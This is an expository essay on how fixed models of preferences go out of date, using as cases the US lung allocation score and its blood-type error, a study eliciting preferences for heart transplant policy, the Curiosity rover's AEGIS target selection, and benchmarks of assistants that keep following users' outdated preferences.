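Each candidate is rated from 0 to 100 per cent on each of nine attributes, such as how urgently they need a transplant and how long they would probably live after one. Each attribute has a weight, and the weights add up to 100 points. For example, a candidate with an urgency rating of 75.608 per cent gets 18.902 of the 25 points for urgency. This is Keeney's additive form, so a candidate's rating on one attribute never changes what another is worth.

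*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the network's lung committee chose the weights. Researchers worked out which weights would roughly reproduce the old rules, which gave priority to candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor. The network also invited the public to compare attributes in pairs, and 196 people took part.

| | Old rules, for adult donors | Public exercise | Score adopted |
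|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of placement, mainly distance | 81% | 10% | 10% |
| Urgency and survival after transplant | 10% | about 50% | 50% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% |

The network had never examined its old rules this way, and their emphasis on distance turned out to be far from what either the public or the committee wanted.

The committee departed from the public's answers on past organ donation but moved towards them on urgency. People gave about 12 per cent to candidates who had once donated an organ, but the committee settled on 5 per cent because such candidates are extremely rare and the points would have had to come from another attribute. Committee members had at first given urgency about three times the weight of survival after transplant, while several groups in the public exercise weighted the two about equally. Simulations predicted 260 deaths on the waiting list with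 equal weights and 231 if urgency counted double, compared with 435 under the old rules. The committee chose equal weights because they gave the best survival before and after transplant combined.

The 196 people were not representative of those affected. According to a meeting summary from OPTN (2020), 44 per cent worked at transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients, a group that included relatives and living donors. Most of that group had already received a transplant or had a relative who had. Only about ten people were waiting for an organ or had a relative who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., where a committee member had encouraged them to take part. The network's staff thought informed answers mattered more than a large sample.

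The *Market Design* blog post *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021) expressed concern about using this method to derive weights from interested parties. The results somewhat supported that concern. Staff of the organizations that recover organs, who have to arrange the transport, gave ease of placement more weight than most other groups did.

The exercise also ran into a problem Keeney had met with Nair, whose answers depended on the period he had in mind. Someone at the committee's meeting suspected that people had been thinking about long-term survival, although the planned score counted only the first year after a transplant. Participants' comments suggested this too, and the committee later extended the period to five years.

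### An error about blood type

People with blood type O can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors. Type O lungs, however, are compatible with every blood type, so type O candidates compete with everyone else for the only lungs they can use. The score gave them extra points to make up for this, on a steep curve that Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, describes. If p is the share of donors whose blood type rules out a match, the curve was

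rating = (100^p − 1) / 99

For type O, p is 0.5002 and the rating is 9.1 per cent. Blood type had a weight of 5 points, so a type O candidate received only 0.455. Only a candidate who could accept no donor would have received the full 5 points, and no blood type is that restrictive. A type A candidate needed to lead by just 0.41 points on the other attributes to rank above a type O candidate for a type O donor's lungs. As with the scaling constants at Woodward-Clyde, the weight alone was a poor guide to how much blood type mattered.

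The committee had considered giving blood type more weight. It decided against this because simulations predicted that type O candidates would receive transplants at a higher rate under the new score anyway, and extra points might have put other candidates at a disadvantage.

In the three months after the score came into use, transplants for type O candidates fell from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type rose. Type O candidates' share of transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent, although they still made up about half of the waiting list. The analysts who had run the simulation then found that their program had mistakenly let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The real allocation system did screen out incompatible donors, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. The error did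 not send anyone an incompatible lung, but it led the committee to give type O candidates too few points.

The network replaced the curve on 27 September 2023, about six and a half months after the score came into use.

| Blood type | Points before the change | Points after the change |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

The committee made this revision to correct an unforeseen effect, not because its values had changed. It had wanted fair access for every blood type from the beginning, and it left all nine weights unchanged. New information about consequences would not normally require a new utility function, but the lung score ranks patients by their characteristics, and the value of giving points for a characteristic depends on the consequences. A grocery system has the same problem if it stores "coffee over tea" but not what the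 customer wants from a hot drink.

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared the periods before and after the correction, adjusting for differences between candidates. The transplant rate for type O rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 47 per cent) but was still the lowest of any blood type, at about half the rate for type A before the correction.

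They also estimated what would have happened if the network had used the corrected points from the start. About 58 more transplants would have gone to type O candidates, and about five fewer type O candidates would have died waiting or become too ill for a transplant. The total number of these deaths and removals would have stayed at about 105, because there would have been about four more among type A candidates. The original error shifted harm from type A to type O candidates, and an analyst who tracked only the total would have missed it. The committee noticed because its monitoring plan included transplants by blood type.

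The new system as a whole did well in its first year. HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* also reports a 29 per cent fall in the rate at which candidates died or became too sick for a transplant while waiting. These figures compare the first year with the period before the change, so other developments in transplant medicine may account for part of the improvement.

The network's August 2023 proposal described the faulty simulation, but only after nine pages of other material. In July 2024, Medical Xpress (2024) reported that a group of transplant surgeons had called the incident "deeply troubling" and criticized the network for not releasing more information. The number of patients affected was still disputed.

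### A second revision, with more disagreement

Two years after the correction, type O candidates were still behind. Transplant rates had risen for every blood type since the old rules, but least for type O. In October 2025, the lung committee reviewed simulations that raised the weight on blood type from 5 per cent to as much as 50. According to OPTN's (2025) summary, larger weights narrowed the gaps without closing them, and a better curve could narrow them further. The committee planned to propose new points on that basis.

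The federal agency was more worried about lungs that went to patients out of order. Organizations that place organs skipped names on the list more often after the new score came in, particularly where distances and transport problems had grown. One of these organizations told the committee that it had done so five times that year, mostly because the donor's family or hospital could not wait. Skipping also affected type O patients, who received 87 per cent of type O donors' lungs when staff followed the list and 78 per cent when they did not.

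On 20 November 2025, the network's board departed from the committee's approach by moving points from blood type and height to ease of travel, according to Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*. The foundation, a patient group that opposes the change, says that every member of the lung committee opposed it too. The new points took effect in May 2026, before the public could comment. When the network later invited comments, ISHLT (2026), the international society for heart and lung transplant specialists, strongly opposed the policy and said there was too little evidence to justify it.

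This revision is harder to classify. Changing the weights means accepting less of one good for more of another, which looks like a change in values. But a defender of the board could say that its aims were the same and it had learned that a priority list doesn't help if staff have to ignore it to place an organ in time. Justifying a change in means requires a simulation or trial showing that fewer lungs would be allocated out of order, while justifying a change in values requires new answers from the people whose values the score represents.

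### Asking about results for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this confusion by asking people about results for the whole system. They object to asking which patient should go first or which attribute should count more, because such questions make people choose a mechanism when they may only know what they want it to achieve.

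For each question, participants chose between two sets of yearly results or said they were too close to call. In one comparison, the second option would mean 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list, but also 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged communities. The program tracked which weights on six results were consistent with the answers so far, and chose each question to rule out many of those that remained. After up to 30 questions, it switched to a slower procedure that is guaranteed to reach a set accuracy if the person answers consistently.

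The 26 people who finished, all recruited from academic communities, answered an average of 39.8 questions and at most 74. Those who gave up did so after about eight questions, and the researchers left them out. These were the average weights:

| Result | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Transplants within a year of listing | 0.12 |
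| Transplants for people who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 |
| Transplants for people from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Distance travelled | 0.04 |

Each participant then answered ten more questions. The linear utility functions predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80.0 per cent excluding those too close to call. Some of the errors were probably response noise, since people in the kidney studies also went against their own usual choices.

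Thirteen participants had explained their choices in writing, so the researchers tested whether language models could use the explanations to make better predictions. The linear functions predicted 82.3 per cent of these participants' answers correctly. The best language model, gpt-6-luna, reached 73.1 per cent from the answers and explanations, and 79.2 per cent when it also had the linear function. With ten questions each, the gap between 82.3 and 79.2 per cent is four answers out of 130. The language models therefore brought no visible improvement, but the test is too small to show that the linear functions are better.

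The researchers used the average weights to train an allocation policy and tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019. It achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US rules. But a much simpler policy, which gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life, achieved 92 per cent. Most of the improvement over current rules therefore did not require eliciting preferences about the other five outcomes.

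No hospital has used the policy, so the study doesn't yet show how such a function holds up over time. It should be easier to maintain than the lung score because, if the supply of donors changes, engineers can calculate a new policy from the same weights. They need to ask people again only if the weights are in doubt. But the method relies even more on the simulation. An error like the one about blood type would distort the program's choice of policy, just as it misled the lung committee, and six totals for the whole country may hide harm to a small group.

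### Choosing rocks on Mars

NASA's Curiosity rover is the kind of machine Doyle and Thomason had in mind, since each drive leaves it among rocks that nobody has seen before. Its ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock and uses the resulting light to determine its composition. Scientists usually choose the target from pictures, which can leave the rover waiting for a day. Since 2016, the rover has also been able to select targets using software called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science). The software finds possible targets in a picture, compares them with the science team's criteria, such as size or brightness, and has ChemCam measure the best match.

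Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2017 that, over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, AEGIS picked the kind of material the team most wanted more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24 per cent without intelligent targeting. Like Yntema and Klem's test with pilots, this measures agreement with the people who set the criteria, not whether those criteria favoured the most informative rocks.

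Almost everything about the rover's case favours a fixed model. The criteria describe things a camera can see, and they only need to last until the team next sends instructions. A poor choice usually wastes one measurement. The scientists see what the rover chose and can change the criteria from Earth when the terrain or their interests change. The results may well change those interests, but the same scientists write the next set of criteria, so they can update the model to match.

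### Assistants that keep to old preferences

A personal assistant's task is harder, because its user rarely writes down any criteria and may not say when those criteria change. Li and colleagues tested this with HorizonBench, a set of 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations.

In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes replies told as stories. After a fire at the restaurant and a national award, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant for a "confidence jolt". The model must choose among five replies, including an inspiring story and a three-step plan. The right answer is the plan, because the story fits her earlier preference rather than her current one.

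Li and colleagues tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of questions each answered correctly, where guessing would get 20 per cent.

| Company | Models and scores |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (52.8), 3.7 Sonnet (47.8), Opus 4 (45.1), Sonnet 4.5 (34.0), 3.5 Haiku (32.5), Sonnet 4 (32.2), 3.5 Sonnet (29.8), Haiku 4.5 (23.0) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.2), 3 Pro (40.9), 3 Flash (25.8), 2.0 Flash (24.7), 2.5 Pro (22.8), 2.0 Flash-Lite (20.9), 2.5 Flash-Lite (19.5), 2.5 Flash (15.7), 3.1 Flash-Lite (15.1) |
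| OpenAI | GPT-4o (24.6), GPT-4.1 (19.5), o3 (16.5), o1 (16.0), o4-mini (15.3), o3-mini (14.9), GPT-5 (13.5), GPT-5 mini (12.5) |

The scores are low partly because of how the researchers selected the questions. They kept only the 9.4 per cent of candidates that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the conversations. With a looser filter, the average score rose by about 12 points.

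The evidence about outdated preferences is consistent but modest. All 25 models did worse when a preference had changed, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong, they chose the old preference 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly. Almost all of that excess came from conversations written by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2 per cent. It was 25.7 per cent for conversations written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6 per cent for those written by Gemini 3 Flash. The models also got most questions about unchanged preferences wrong, which means much of their difficulty was unrelated to change.

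The most informative experiment tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. The researchers removed everything irrelevant from the conversations, then added one sentence in which the user states the change.

| Model | All conversations | Relevant conversations only | Change stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 28.5% | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| gemini-4-argon | 63.5% | 58.0% | 69.0% |

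Removing the irrelevant material did not help, so the models were failing to infer the new preference from the evidence, not simply losing the evidence in a long history. When three people saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event, their majority choice matched the intended answer for 87 per cent of a sample of 60 questions. The remaining questions may be unclear even to a careful reader. Real people also respond differently to a fire or a promotion, so an assistant that confidently inferred a new preference from such news would sometimes be wrong.

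A sensible assistant might ask whether the user's preferences had changed, but the test only let the model choose among five replies. Adding one sentence improved the results, which suggests that the user's answer would help, although gpt-6-astra still got half of the questions wrong after the user had stated the change.

Memory software didn't solve the problem. Every model tested did worse when given only the ten passages that best matched the question than when given the full history. Searching for a preference about encouragement, for example, does not turn up a conversation about a fire. The two newer models also did worse when they wrote notes about the user and then answered from those notes, even though they were told to record any changes. Gemini-4-argon's score fell from 58.0 to 42.0 per cent. Such notes are a kind of fixed model, and the details they leave out can no longer be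 used to correct them.

Search was more useful in *RealPref*, a benchmark of 100 invented users with 1,300 preferences, introduced in *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two versions of Qwen3. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the written answers. Scores fell as conversations grew longer and users expressed their preferences less directly. For the longest histories, supplying the five most relevant passages helped more than reminding the model to consider the user's preferences.

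The two benchmarks probably give different results for search because preferences change only in HorizonBench, where search can find one the user has since abandoned. In RealPref, a preference the user has expressed still holds at the end, so the task is mostly to find it. A company that tested its assistant only on stable preferences could therefore adopt a memory system that makes the assistant worse at noticing change.

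Guo and colleagues also tested whether models could extend a preference to a new subject, for example from cruelty-free cosmetics to eco-friendly cleaning products. The models were worse at this than at following preferences the user had expressed. A reminder helped, which suggests that they were sometimes able to make the connection but did not make it without prompting.

### Who notices an error, and who can correct it

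These systems differ in how quickly their models go out of date, how serious the consequences of an error are, and who is allowed to revise the models.

| System | What is likely to change first | Cost of an error | Who can revise the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung score | The effects of the rules and how staff apply them | Longer waits, and some deaths | The network's board |
| AEGIS | The terrain and the team's interests | Usually one measurement | The scientists who set the criteria |
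| Personal assistant | The user's circumstances and preferences | Usually a poor reply, perhaps repeated for months | The user, if the assistant takes in the correction |

The worst failure, the lung score, happened because its designers misjudged the consequences. Rapid change was not the cause, since the public's values probably moved very little in the six months after March 2023. The high stakes justified a monitoring plan that exposed the fault within months, but they also make experiments harder. A rover can try new criteria on the next drive, whereas every change to the lung score moves some patients down the list.

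Who can revise a model matters as much as how quickly they can do it. On Mars, the people who suffer from a bad choice can correct it themselves. Lung patients can only send comments to a board, and in 2026 the network asked for comments after the new points had already taken effect. Robo-adviser clients are somewhere in between, since they can change their own risk scores but some companies discourage frequent changes.

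An assistant's user has the most direct control in principle, because she can say what she wants now. But she may not know that the assistant has stored an old preference, and nobody publishes a three-month report on her conversations. If the assistant gives her a story when she would have preferred a plan, she may decide that it isn't much help with debates.
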